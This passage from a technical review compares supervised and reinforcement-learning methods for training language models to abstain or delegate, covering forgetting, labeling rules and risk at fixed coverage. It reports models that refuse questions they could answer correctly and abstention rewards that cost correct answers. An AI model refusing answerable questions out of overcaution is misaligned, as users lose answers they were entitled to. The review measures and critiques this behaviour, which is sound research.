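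Starting SFT with the same warm-up as RL, on questions the model had sometimes chosen to solve and sometimes to delegate, improved the model's decisions in all four settings but did almost nothing to preserve its ability to solve questions. The choice of examples therefore explains only a small part of RL's advantage over SFT.

The *probe* is a separate classifier that reads the frozen model's internal representation of the question and predicts whether the model can solve it. Because the model is frozen, training the probe can't harm its ability to solve questions. The probe's Macro F1 was about 0.14 lower than RL's in mathematics and 0.11 lower in science.

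Label-only SFT nearly matched RL's decisions on the larger models in mathematics, but no experiment combined it with a repair. A developer could train a LoRA adapter on the labels alone, attach it for the decision and remove it before solving. The original model would then do the solving, so its original labels would stay valid. This setup would be a stronger baseline to compare with RL than any SFT repair in the table.

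### Question-level stability under RL

Gains and losses on individual questions can cancel out in the Capability Ratio, so Yang and colleagues also compared each question's capability label before and after RL. They did this for Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each trained on either mathematics or science, using 490 mathematics questions and 722 programming problems. On average, 4.5% of the labels changed.

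Some labels would have changed by chance alone. To estimate how many, the researchers sampled 32 attempts per question from the original model. If *c* of the 32 are correct, a random five of them contain at least one correct attempt with probability

π = 1 − C(32 − *c*, 5)/C(32, 5),

where C(*n*, 5) is the number of ways to choose five attempts from *n*. Two independent labels then disagree with probability 2π(1 − π). That is about 50% for a question with 4 correct attempts out of 32, and 4% for one with 16. Averaging over all the questions gives the 5.4% chance disagreement mentioned earlier, slightly more than the 4.5% observed.

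The check could still have missed small changes. According to Yang and colleagues, the confidence intervals rule out extra label changes of more than about 2–3 percentage points. The any-correct rule also hides some losses. If a model's success rate on a question falls from 90% to 60%, it still has a 99% chance of solving the question at least once in five attempts, so the label will rarely change.

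A direct comparison of success rates used 32 attempts per question before training and 32 after. After correction for the large number of tests, 32 of 4,848 comparisons showed a statistically significant change, all in programming. The test detects only large changes on a single question. If the model solved a question in 16 of the 32 attempts before training, the test would register a change only if it succeeded in about 30 or about 2 afterwards. The test would miss a fall from 16 to 8, although average accuracy would drop if such falls were common and gains on other questions did not offset them.

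There is good evidence that RL did not substantially change which mathematics and programming problems these two models could solve. The researchers did not check this for science questions or for the SFT models.

### Why supervised targets cause forgetting

Forgetting after fine-tuning is a general problem, and most research on it concerns models learning a new task, such as mathematics or tool use. One common explanation is that supervised targets are *off-policy*, meaning the model would be unlikely to write them itself.

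Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, show how this differs from RL by writing SFT as a form of RL. In this version the model samples its own outputs, and only an exact copy of the target earns a reward, which equals

1/P(target | question).

A target that the model would produce half the time gets a reward of 2, and one it would produce once in a thousand attempts gets 1,000. The larger reward exactly compensates for how rarely the model would sample the target. SFT can therefore train a model to write text very unlike its usual output, whereas ordinary RL mostly strengthens outputs the model already produces.

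In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether this affects forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for both SFT and GRPO. They then compared models with similar accuracy on the new task, measuring older abilities on six unrelated benchmarks. RL left those abilities nearly unchanged, while SFT reduced them as accuracy on the new task rose, most steeply in mathematics. Their GRPO runs had no KL penalty, so the penalty can't explain the difference.

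Of the quantities tested, the KL divergence between the original and trained models on inputs from the new task best predicted forgetting under both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In the language-model experiments, a quadratic curve based on this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. In experiments on a small image classifier, it explained 96%, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34–58%.

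Shenfeld and colleagues trained an image classifier to label handwritten digits as even or odd, counting any even digit as a correct label for an even image. They measured forgetting by how well it still recognised items of clothing, which it had learned to do earlier. SFT on arbitrary correct labels caused more forgetting than RL, but SFT on the correct labels closest to the network's original outputs caused less. This is strong evidence that the choice of targets matters more than whether the training is supervised.

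An example shows why RL tends to stay close to the original model. Suppose the model gives one correct answer a probability of 0.3, another correct answer 0.1, and wrong answers 0.6 in total. Removing the wrong answers and rescaling gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The KL divergence from the original distribution is then ln(1/0.4), or 0.92, the smallest possible for a model that is always correct. If a supervised dataset always used the less likely correct answer as its target, a model that matched it would have a divergence of ln(1/0.1), or 2.30, and would be no more accurate.

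Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the correct policy that diverges least from the starting model. One condition is that the available policies form a convex set, which may not be true for a neural network. The proof also measures divergence in the opposite direction from the measure that best predicted forgetting, though both directions predicted it well in the image experiments. They say they can't explain why a shift on the new task should damage older abilities.

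In self-assessment, each question has one correct decision but many acceptable reasons for it. RL scores only the decision, so the model can keep writing reasons in its usual way. Label-only SFT trains the model to give a decision without a reason, and SFT on a teacher's reasons trains it to copy the teacher's wording. This is consistent with the large gap between label-only SFT and RL in the Capability Ratios.

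This explanation fits the results for self-written reasons less well. Training on a model's own reasons should change it less than training on a teacher's, but it preserved more ability in only 5 of the 12 comparisons. This may be partly because Yang and colleagues gave the model the correct label before it wrote the reason. A model that almost always chose "solve" then had to justify "delegate" on many questions, which it would seldom have done unprompted.

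### Replications and disputes

Chen and colleagues found the same difference between SFT and RL in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 8 billion parameters. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on an arithmetic puzzle, for example, SFT raised its accuracy on the puzzle by 25.5 percentage points but lowered its average accuracy on other tasks by 36.4 points. GRPO raised puzzle accuracy by 60.4 points with no loss elsewhere. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

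Researchers disagree about which feature of RL protects against forgetting. Lai and colleagues, in *Reinforcement fine-tuning naturally mitigates forgetting in continual post-training* (2025), credited the way RL computes advantages. Chen and colleagues tested this by running REINFORCE, an older RL algorithm, without an advantage estimate. It learned the new tasks less well than GRPO but caused similarly little forgetting in most cases. Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL that learned only from correct outputs behaved like GRPO, while an offline method with both correct and incorrect examples behaved like SFT. Both results favour on-policy data as the explanation.

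The role of KL divergence is less settled. Chen and colleagues report that divergence and forgetting were not always linked in their experiments. They also found that SFT caused severe forgetting even when the training data were correct answers sampled from the original model. This is hard to reconcile with the KL explanation, because keeping only the correct samples gives the distribution of only correct answers that is closest to the original model. The two findings may be compatible if repeated training on a limited set of samples pulls the model towards those particular texts instead of the whole distribution.

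Forgetting largely disappeared when Chen and colleagues generated new answers from the current model at the start of each epoch and fine-tuned it on only the correct ones. Accuracy on the new task matched or exceeded that of ordinary SFT. The method takes less compute than full RL because it doesn't need new answers at every step.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows that, in a simple linear classifier, supervised fine-tuning can cause forgetting even when the labels are correct. The classifier produces one-token outputs, and several outputs can have the same meaning. If the supervised examples consistently use one of these, training fits that stylistic preference along with the meaning, which can shift the boundary between meanings and disrupt previously correct predictions. RL avoids this if it starts with no preference between equivalent outputs and uses exact gradients,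 though sampling a limited number of prompts introduces some deviation. These results may not hold for a language model that writes out its reasoning, which is much more complex than a one-token linear model.

For self-assessment, the most informative missing experiment is SFT on newly generated decisions. At the start of each epoch, the current model would write several assessments of each question, and training would use only those with the correct decision. The developer could also re-probe the labels each time to reflect any change in the solver. If this matched RL on both Macro F1 and the Capability Ratio, developers could get RL's benefits from supervised training on regularly updated data.

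## Training trials with "I don't know" targets and abstention rewards

In most trials of abstention training, the model says "I don't know" in place of an answer, without first making a separate decision about whether to answer. In the early, supervised trials, researchers identified the questions a model got wrong and fine-tuned it on those questions with refusals as the target responses. Later trials used rewards instead of target responses.

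### Targets built from a model's errors

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) ran a model once over the training questions and compared each answer with the reference. In the main version, every training target is the reference answer followed by "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly, or "I am unsure" if it had not. The trained model still answers every question, but an operator can use its stated confidence to decide which answers to withhold.

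A variant, R-Tuning-R, trains the model to abstain on questions it got wrong, with one of 16 phrases such as "It is impossible to know" as the target. The table shows results, in percentages, for held-out questions on the same subjects as the training data. The questions come from ParaRel, which covers simple facts such as a person's citizenship, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions.

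| Test and model | Share answered by R-Tuning-R | Accuracy on those answers | Accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning, all questions | Accuracy before training, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, LLaMA-7B | 44.1 | 86.0 | 63.7 | 37.8 |
| ParaRel, LLaMA-13B | 44.0 | 87.1 | 66.5 | 41.5 |
| MMLU, LLaMA-7B | 9.6 | 46.4 | 33.3 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, LLaMA-13B | 42.5 | 57.5 | 43.0 | 41.4 |

On ParaRel, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with refusal targets got 37.9% of all questions right and 6.2% wrong. With ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers, it got 63.7% right and 36.3% wrong. Refusal targets therefore reduced wrong answers by 30 percentage points and correct answers by 26.

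That loss is a sign that the labels went out of date during training. The model got 37.8% of the questions right before training, so its labels marked most questions as unknown. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy to 63.7%, perhaps partly by teaching it the expected form of answer. R-Tuning-R trained the model to refuse kinds of questions it could have learned to answer, and the model then answered 44.1% of questions, which is closer to its accuracy before training than to its accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning.

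The MMLU labels have a different weakness, which is that a single attempt can't distinguish knowledge from a lucky guess. The smaller model's original accuracy was 26.8%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. If the model either knew an answer or guessed at random, about nine in ten of its correct answers were lucky guesses. In this case, refusing 90% of the questions is reasonable.

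For the main version, Zhang, Diao and colleagues ranked the answers by confidence and calculated *average precision*, which is high when correct answers rank above wrong ones. On familiar subjects, the main version scored less than one point higher than ordinary fine-tuning in five of six comparisons. In the sixth, LLaMA-13B on MMLU, it scored 68.9 against 51.9.

### Stricter labels and needless refusals

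In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-7b-chat answer trivia questions from TriviaQA ten times each. They counted a question as known only if all ten answers were correct. The training target was one of the model's own correct answers for known questions and a fixed refusal for all others.

They compared SFT on these targets with a prompt that told the model to say when it didn't know the answer, and with three methods that learn from pairs of better and worse outputs. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains on the pairs directly. *Best-of-ten* samples ten outputs and keeps the one that a separate reward model scores highest. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), an RL algorithm, trains on freshly sampled outputs scored by the same reward model. The table gives percentages of all test questions.

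| Method | Correct answers | Refusals of unknown questions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.4 | 29.6 | 66.9 |
| SFT | 28.6 | 46.2 | 74.8 |
| DPO | 39.3 | 38.6 | 77.9 |
| Best-of-ten | 38.4 | 40.6 | 79.0 |
| PPO | 35.9 | 40.6 | 76.5 |

According to the labels, the original model could answer 45% of the test questions correctly, but the SFT model refused 43% of these. The PPO model gave 7.3 points more correct answers than the SFT model and 5.6 points fewer correct refusals, so its combined total was only 1.7 points higher. Which model is preferable depends mostly on how much a correct refusal is worth relative to a correct answer.

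The labels themselves encourage caution. A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time gets ten out of ten right only 35% of the time, so most such questions are labeled with a refusal. The sum in the table counts these refusals as successes, even though the model would usually have answered correctly. Cheng and colleagues found that looser labels produced more correct answers and fewer refusals.

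Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, may add to the problem. Cheng and colleagues used it to test the SFT model. Suppose 40% of the training questions in some group have the refusal as their target. On similar questions, a well-fitted model then gives the single fixed refusal a probability of 0.4 and divides the remaining 0.6 among possible answers, which differ from question to question. If the best answer gets 0.3, greedy decoding is likely to produce the refusal, even though the model puts more probability on answering than on refusing.

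Labels from a different model do much more harm. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on labels from Baichuan2-7B, a model of similar size, its correct answers fell from 28.6% to 8.9% of all questions, and needless refusals rose from 19.2% to 36.4%. With labels from Mistral-7B, correct answers fell to 18.4%. Both sets of labels contained more refusals than Llama's own, so the mismatch is only part of the cause. Still, a model that has changed during training has a milder form of the same mismatch, because its labels describe an earlier version of it.

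### A reward of +1, 0 and −1

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) needs no labels of this kind. It uses GRPO with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Wei, Yang and colleagues trained on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, both with and without web pages retrieved for each question.

Their comparisons included ordinary SFT on reference answers and RL with a *binary reward*, which gives −1 to both abstentions and errors. They also included two supervised abstention methods, R-Tuning and *rejection sampling fine-tuning* (RFT). For both, they sampled 256 answers per question and used "I don't know" as the target if all were wrong. For the other questions, their version of R-Tuning trained the model on the reference answer. RFT trained the model on its own reasoning that ended in the desired answer or abstention. Each cell gives the percentage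 of CRAG questions answered correctly, then the percentage answered wrongly. The model abstained on nearly all the rest.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, no pages | Llama-3.1-8B, no pages | Qwen2.5-7B, with pages | Llama-3.1-8B, with pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 30.6 / 48.1 | 40.1 / 44.5 | 49.0 / 38.4 | 48.8 / 43.5 |
| Ordinary SFT | 24.3 / 75.7 | 28.9 / 71.1 | 48.8 / 51.2 | 50.7 / 49.3 |
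| R-Tuning | 14.5 / 21.9 | 25.8 / 39.5 | 48.4 / 35.0 | 48.4 / 33.1 |
| RFT | 29.9 / 46.7 | 40.4 / 48.1 | 54.0 / 31.4 | 45.1 / 48.8 |
| RL, binary reward | 35.3 / 64.5 | 42.8 / 57.2 | 53.7 / 45.3 | 60.3 / 39.5 |
| TruthRL | 24.9 / 8.7 | 38.7 / 16.3 | 50.4 / 17.3 | 56.6 / 19.4 |

TruthRL gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than R-Tuning in all four settings, so its advantage doesn't depend on how much an abstention is worth. RFT kept more correct answers than R-Tuning. In one setting, Qwen with web pages, it gave 3.6 points more correct answers than TruthRL, but also 14.1 points more wrong ones. RFT would be the better choice there only if a wrong answer did less than about a quarter as much harm as a correct one did good.

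R-Tuning's targets are bare answers, and the resulting loss of reasoning probably explains part of the difference between R-Tuning and TruthRL. Without web pages, models trained with R-Tuning or ordinary SFT gave far fewer correct answers than the untrained models. Models trained with RFT, whose targets include reasoning, gave about as many as the untrained models. Label-only training did similar damage in the experiments by Yang and colleagues.

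The labels also favour answering at much lower success rates than the reward does. With 256 attempts, a question is more likely than not to get an answer as its target if the model's success rate is above 0.3%, whereas TruthRL's reward favours answering only above 50%. A supervised model that learned its labels perfectly would guess far more often than TruthRL, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of RL.

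Some of TruthRL's gain comes from better question answering rather than from abstention. RL with the binary reward raised Llama's correct answers from 48.8% to 60.3% when the model was given web pages, but it also removed almost all abstentions. If a group of sampled outputs contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the binary reward gives every output −1, so every advantage is zero and GRPO does not favor abstentions over wrong answers. TruthRL's reward gives the abstentions in such a group a positive advantage.

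Wei and colleagues describe groups with at least one correct answer as discouraging abstention. By the advantage formula, this is true only if the group contains more correct answers than wrong ones, which matches the 50% threshold. For example, a group with one correct answer, three abstentions and four wrong answers has a mean reward of −0.375, so abstaining still has a positive advantage.

Wei and colleagues checked whether the TruthRL model abstained when it should by examining questions that almost no method answered correctly. It abstained on 84.5% of them, while the models trained with ordinary SFT or the binary reward answered nearly all of them incorrectly.

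#### Adding labels to the reward

Wei and colleagues also combined the reward with their 256-attempt labels. On questions marked as unknown, the model received +1 for abstaining and −1 for anything else, including a correct answer. For Llama with web pages, correct answers fell from 56.6% to 54.6% and wrong answers rose from 19.4% to 21.9%. They attribute this to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changes. This is plausible because a model that learns the answer to a marked question is still penalized for giving it. However, they did not measure the labels again after training, so the evidence is indirect.

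Adding the same labels to the binary reward did reduce wrong answers, from 39.5% to 30.6%. The binary reward alone never favours abstaining, so even outdated information about the model's limits was useful.

#### Checking answers and refreshing data

RL without labels depends heavily on the program that checks the answers. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model checker with fixed rules, the trained model answered no questions correctly, answered 3.6% wrongly and abstained on the rest. This probably happened because the rules rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. Before training, Llama with web pages gave only slightly more correct answers than wrong ones, so a modest number of such rejections would make answering every question earn less reward than abstaining. Che and colleagues identify this as one of the conditions for collapse.

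A comparison with DPO suggests that training on new outputs from the current model also helps. Wei and colleagues scored each model by its percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Llama with web pages scored 6.8 after DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs. When they rebuilt the pairs from the latest model after each round, the score rose to 28.0 in the third round and then fell to 19.0 in the fourth. TruthRL, which samples new outputs throughout training, scored 37.2.

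### Heavier penalties for wrong answers

Mohamadi and colleagues' method, Reinforced Hesitation, varies the penalty for errors instead of keeping it at 1. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles and tested it on 10,000, about a third of them hard. In each puzzle, the model has to work out which of five to seven people always lie and which always tell the truth. They used the RL algorithm Dr. GRPO, which avoids the distortion caused by GRPO's division by the standard deviation by omitting that step.

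With no penalty, the model got about 84% of the puzzles right and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it got 77.5% right and abstained on 19.5%, and the remaining 3% were wrong answers or outputs in an invalid format. It abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones. Accuracy on answered puzzles rose from 84% with no penalty to 95% with a penalty of 1, 97% with a penalty of 2 and more than 99% with a penalty of 10.

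These abstentions depended on the attempt as well as the puzzle. Mohamadi and colleagues asked the model trained with a penalty of 1 again after each abstention, up to 64 times in all. It then abstained on only 0.5% of the puzzles and got 92.5% right, solving about three-quarters of those it had first declined. Because the model reasons before it abstains, "I don't know" can mean that one line of reasoning failed on a puzzle the model can solve. A developer who treats such an abstention as proof of inability would delegate many puzzles unnecessarily.

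The penalty used in training fixes each model's level of caution in these trials. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to make that level adjustable by training Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics with penalties drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, and stating the penalty in the prompt. This model's abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points across the range, compared with 34 points across separately trained models.

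The single model did slightly worse than one trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five values. A model that ignored the stated penalty would do best by following the threshold for that average, 78%, so the result suggests that the single model mostly learned a policy suited to the average penalty. Cheng and colleagues tried a supervised version, combining labels of different strictness and stating the required confidence in the prompt. At the strictest setting, this model correctly answered 27.4% of the trivia questions, slightly fewer than their ordinary SFT model.

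### The cost in correct answers

Raising the reward for abstaining makes the model withhold correct answers as well as wrong ones. To measure this, Wei and colleagues gave Llama web pages and trained it with three different rewards for abstaining, keeping the reward at +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The percentages below are of all CRAG questions.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
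|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the abstention reward from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 points and correct answers by only 1.1. Raising it again to +0.5 cut wrong answers by 3.6 points and correct answers by 6.1. The second step moves the ideal threshold for answering from 50% to 75%, so the model should have success rates in that range on the questions it newly declines. Of the answers lost in that step, 63% were correct, consistent with that prediction.

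Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance. But their main score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which equals the average reward when abstaining earns 0. If an abstention is instead worth half a correct answer, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 scores 51.6, compared with 49.2 for the model trained with 0. The best reward therefore depends on how much an abstention is worth in a given application.

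Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (*Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, 2026) used the same three-part reward, with an adjustable value for "I don't know", on medical multiple-choice questions and competition mathematics. They too found that raising the reward for abstaining replaced wrong answers with abstentions but also reduced the number of correct answers.

In the competition mathematics trials by Mohamadi and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B also gave fewer correct answers as the penalty for errors increased. Without a penalty, it answered 88.6% of problems correctly and 11.4% incorrectly, and almost never abstained. A penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers to 6.25% and correct answers only slightly, to 87.6%. A penalty of 10 reduced wrong answers to 2.75%, but correct answers fell to about 63% and abstentions rose to 34.4%.

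Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 therefore removed about seven correct answers for each error it prevented. That is worthwhile if an error does more than seven times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Mohamadi and colleagues selected the training checkpoint they reported by its reward on the same validation problems, so these figures may be slightly optimistic.

### Rewarding agreement between samples

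A reward can be based on the model's confidence as well as on correctness. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) describes FISCORE, a GRPO method that samples a group of outputs for each question, clusters answers with the same meaning, and uses the clusters to estimate the model's confidence in each sample. The reward then reflects that confidence. For example, if twelve of sixteen samples answer "Paris" or "the French capital" and the other four each name a different city, the twelve form one cluster with much more support than any of the other answers.

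Measuring agreement among a model's sampled answers gives a finer signal than a single label per question. Because the estimate comes from the model's current outputs, it can also follow changes in what the model knows. But agreement is only indirect evidence of correctness, because a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in every sample.

In a variant of R-Tuning, a supervised method, Zhang, Diao and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and labelled the half of the questions with the least agreement as "unsure", without checking whether the answers were correct. On familiar subjects, models trained on these labels ranked answers better than models trained on correctness labels in four of six comparisons. The largest gain was for LLaMA-7B on MMLU, where average precision rose from 59.1 to 64.7. A single correct answer on MMLU is often a lucky guess, and sampling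 ten answers makes such guesses easier to recognise.

### Supervised training before reinforcement learning

Some developers use SFT and then RL. A short supervised stage can teach the wording and format of abstention to a model that rarely abstains, and RL then adjusts when it does so. Cheng and colleagues got their PPO result from this sequence, because their reward model started from an SFT model trained on half of their questions.

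*Abstain-R1* (2026) trains Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with SFT and then GRPO. The SFT dataset, Abstain-CoT, includes unanswerable questions whose target responses decline to answer, then ask for clarification or name the missing information. For example, if a user asked for the total price of some pens without saying how many, the response would decline and ask for the number. The developers ran SFT for ten epochs and kept the checkpoint from the third, which scored best on an abstention test. They then trained that checkpoint with GRPO on a separate dataset, SUM.

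*Abstain-R1* trains a model to detect when a question is missing information, which overlaps only partly with self-assessment. A model could do this perfectly and still fail to identify which complete questions are too hard for it.

Jha and colleagues used R-Tuning to teach the model to abstain before using RL to reward abstention. Their reward also enforced a tagged output format for the medical questions, but not for mathematics, where they wanted to preserve the model's ability to give open-ended answers.

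*REIN* (2026) uses a short supervised stage to teach the model an output format in which it reviews its own reasoning and marks it as reliable or not. GRPO then rewards correct final answers, correct format, accurate reviews and appropriate abstention. The evaluation includes R-Tuning on the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B. It reports overall accuracy (counting abstentions as errors), accuracy on answered questions, and *H-Proxy*, the share of wrong answers that the model judged to be reliable.

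Across four benchmarks, overall accuracy averaged 71.5% for REIN and 62.2% for R-Tuning. On three of them, REIN answered more questions and was more accurate on those it answered, so its advantage there did not come from answering fewer questions. On the fourth, R-Tuning's overall accuracy was one point higher. Depending on the benchmark, R-Tuning labeled 12.4% to 27.5% of its wrong answers as reliable, and REIN labeled 9.0% to 15.0%.

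Like TruthRL's results, REIN's favour a method that includes RL over R-Tuning. They are weaker evidence about RL itself, because REIN also adds a review step and its own supervised stage. Separating these effects would require comparing a model with neither stage to models trained on the same questions with the supervised stage alone, RL alone, and both. The supervised-only model should include the review format, since writing a review may improve decisions even without RL.

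### Differences between the trials

The supervised trials differ from one another almost as much as they differ from RL. For each design, the table shows the success rate on a group of similar questions above which answering is better or more common than abstaining.

| Method | Rule or reward | Answer when the success rate exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning, original | One attempt is correct | 50% |
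| SFT by Cheng and colleagues | All ten attempts are correct | 93% |
| R-Tuning as run by Wei and colleagues | At least one of 256 attempts is correct | 0.3% |
| TruthRL | +1, 0, −1 | 50% |
| Reinforced Hesitation, penalty of 10 | +1, 0, −10 | 91% |

"Supervised abstention training" can thus mean training a model to answer only questions it is nearly certain to get right, or almost any question it has some chance of getting right. These different labeling rules may partly explain the frequent refusals in the trial by Cheng and colleagues and the frequent errors of R-Tuning in the TruthRL trial. To compare the training methods fairly, a developer would label a question as known when at least half of the model's attempts succeed, include the model's reasoning in the targets, and refresh the labels during training, but none of these supervised trials does all three.

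The papers also grade answers differently. Zhang, Diao and colleagues looked for the reference answer in the first few tokens of the output, while Cheng and colleagues looked for it anywhere in the response. Cheng and colleagues' method agrees with human judgements on TriviaQA about 90% of the time. Wei and colleagues used a language model as the judge. When they tried three judges on Llama with web pages, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones stayed between 35.6 and 39.7 for TruthRL and between 14.9 and 18.0 for R-Tuning, so the choice of judge does not explain the gap between the two methods. The choice of judge, base model and questions could still affect comparisons between papers.

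Answer rates also vary between methods within a single trial. In the TruthRL comparison using Llama with web pages, R-Tuning answered 81.5% of the questions and was right on 59% of those, while TruthRL answered 76.0% and was right on 74% of those. TruthRL's higher accuracy may come partly from answering fewer questions. Zhang and colleagues retrained models with both methods and compared them at equal coverage, using a version of R-Tuning that always answers and then states whether it is sure.

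## Comparison at equal answer rates

Zhang and colleagues compared each abstention-trained model with the model it started from, using selective answering to make the starting model answer the same share of questions. A difference in risk therefore can't come simply from one system answering fewer questions. Their results are the main challenge to the view that abstention training teaches a model to decide better when to answer.

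### Better answers or better choices

At fixed coverage, training can lower risk either by improving the answers the model gives or by making it withhold more of the answers that would have been wrong.

Suppose the starting model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. After abstention training, the model answers 70. Among those 70, training has corrected 5 answers and broken 2. Of the 30 questions the model withholds, the starting model got 24 wrong. The number of errors left is

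40 − (5 − 2) − 24 = 13,

and the risk is 13/70, or 18.6%.

The same count works for any number of questions. Let *c* be the coverage and *r*₀ the starting model's error rate on all questions. Dividing the remaining errors by the number of questions answered gives

risk = *r*₀/*c* − *a* − *d*(1 − *c*)/*c*.

Here *a*, which Zhang and colleagues call *answering ability*, is the number of corrected answers minus the number of broken ones, divided by the number of questions answered. Their *distinguishing ability*, *d*, is the share of withheld questions that the starting model got wrong. In the example, *a* is 3/70 and *d* is 24/30, so the risk is 57.1% − 4.3% − 34.3% = 18.6%, calculated from unrounded values.

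Selective answering with the starting model leaves every answer as it was, so *a* is zero. If it also withheld 24 wrong answers, 16 errors would remain and the risk would be 22.9%. The trained model's advantage of 4.3 points would then come entirely from better answers.

The effect of *d* on risk grows as coverage falls. Raising *d* by one percentage point lowers risk by 0.43 points when the model answers 70% of questions and by 4 points when it answers 20%.

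### What TruthRL gained

Zhang and colleagues used two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. They trained each model on each of three sets of factual questions (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA), which gives nine settings. In each setting, they applied R-Tuning, TruthRL and a third method, UCPO, to the same starting model with the same training questions. The models had no documents to consult.

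For selective answering, they tried three confidence scores: the average log-probability of the tokens in the final answer, P(True), and *semantic entropy*. To compute semantic entropy, they sampled ten more answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. Low entropy counts as high confidence. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree, 0.50 if eight name one city and two name another, and 2.30 if all ten differ.

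On average, the starting model had been wrong on 84.29% of the questions that TruthRL declined to answer. At the same coverage, 84.64% of the answers withheld by semantic entropy were wrong, compared with 74.84% for P(True) and 59.47% for log-probability. The risk formula implies that the starting models got about 55% of all questions wrong on average, so withholding answers by log-probability was hardly better than withholding them at random. Semantic entropy was ahead of TruthRL in six of the nine settings, and the two never differed by more than 1.4 points.

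TruthRL still had lower risk than semantic entropy in eight of the nine settings, and its average risk across all nine was 26.9%, compared with 31.3% for semantic entropy. Its net gain from better answers was positive in every setting and averaged 5.07 points. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, TruthRL's risk was 16.2%, compared with 22.1% for semantic entropy. Better answers lowered TruthRL's risk by 6.1 points, while slightly worse choices of which questions to answer raised it by 0.2 points.

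The exception was Qwen3-8B on PopQA, where TruthRL answered only 20% of the questions. Semantic entropy was one point better in *d*, which equals about four points of risk at that coverage. This outweighed TruthRL's gain of 1.2 points from better answers.

The split is arithmetically exact, but *d* is an imperfect measure of how well a trained model judges itself. It counts withholding an answer as a good decision if the starting model got the question wrong, so, like the original capability labels, it describes the model before training. In the example with 100 questions, suppose that training left the withheld answers unchanged. The trained model would then have 37 wrong answers and withhold 24 of them, or 65%. Selective answering has the same *d* but withholds 24 of 40 wrong answers, or 60%. Training may also have taught the model the answers to some questions it still withholds, which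 would make its choices worse than *d* suggests. Researchers could check this by making TruthRL answer the questions it declined, as Che and colleagues did with their collapsed model.

### Training for accuracy and then thresholding

If TruthRL's advantage comes mainly from better answers, ordinary accuracy training should provide much of it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with *Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select* (TAPS). TAPS trains the model using GRPO with a binary reward for correct answers, then uses selective answering to withhold the trained model's least confident answers.

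Their best score on average came from a *probe*, here a logistic regression that uses the model's internal state at the last token of its response to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. They fitted it after accuracy training, using the trained model's answers to training questions and a judge's verdict on each.

The table gives the average risk, in per cent, over the nine settings. In each row, every system answers the same share of questions as the method in the first column. The numbers after TruthRL are its rewards for abstaining.

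| Coverage set by | Risk of that method | Starting model, semantic entropy | Starting model, probe | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98 | 23.61 | 24.77 | 22.83 | 20.86 |
| TruthRL (+0.5) | 28.08 | 31.40 | 31.46 | 27.46 | 25.95 |
| TruthRL (0) | 26.93 | 31.29 | 31.46 | 27.39 | 26.04 |
| TruthRL (−0.5) | 27.33 | 30.97 | 31.18 | 26.97 | 25.88 |
| UCPO | 31.96 | 24.63 | 26.14 | 25.53 | 22.55 |

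TAPS with a probe had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons across TruthRL's three versions, and its risk was 1.49 points lower on average over all 27. This lead came from Qwen3-8B, where TAPS had lower risk in all nine comparisons, by an average of 5.05 points. On the two instruction-tuned models, TAPS had lower risk in 8 of 18 comparisons, but its risk was 0.30 points higher on average.

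The 27 comparisons also overlap, because in each setting the three versions of TruthRL answer similar shares of the questions and are compared with the same accuracy-trained model. With TruthRL's usual reward of 0, TAPS won six of nine comparisons, and its risk was 0.9 points lower on average. These results are good evidence that TAPS can match TruthRL, and weaker evidence that it is better. TruthRL improved Qwen3-8B's answers by only 3.1 points on average, compared with 6.1 on the other two models, which may partly explain why it fell behind on that model.

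Grading errors probably don't explain the result. People checked 300 outputs and agreed with the judge on 91% of them. The judge was about equally reliable for TruthRL and for accuracy-trained models, and nearly all its mistakes were correct answers that it marked wrong.

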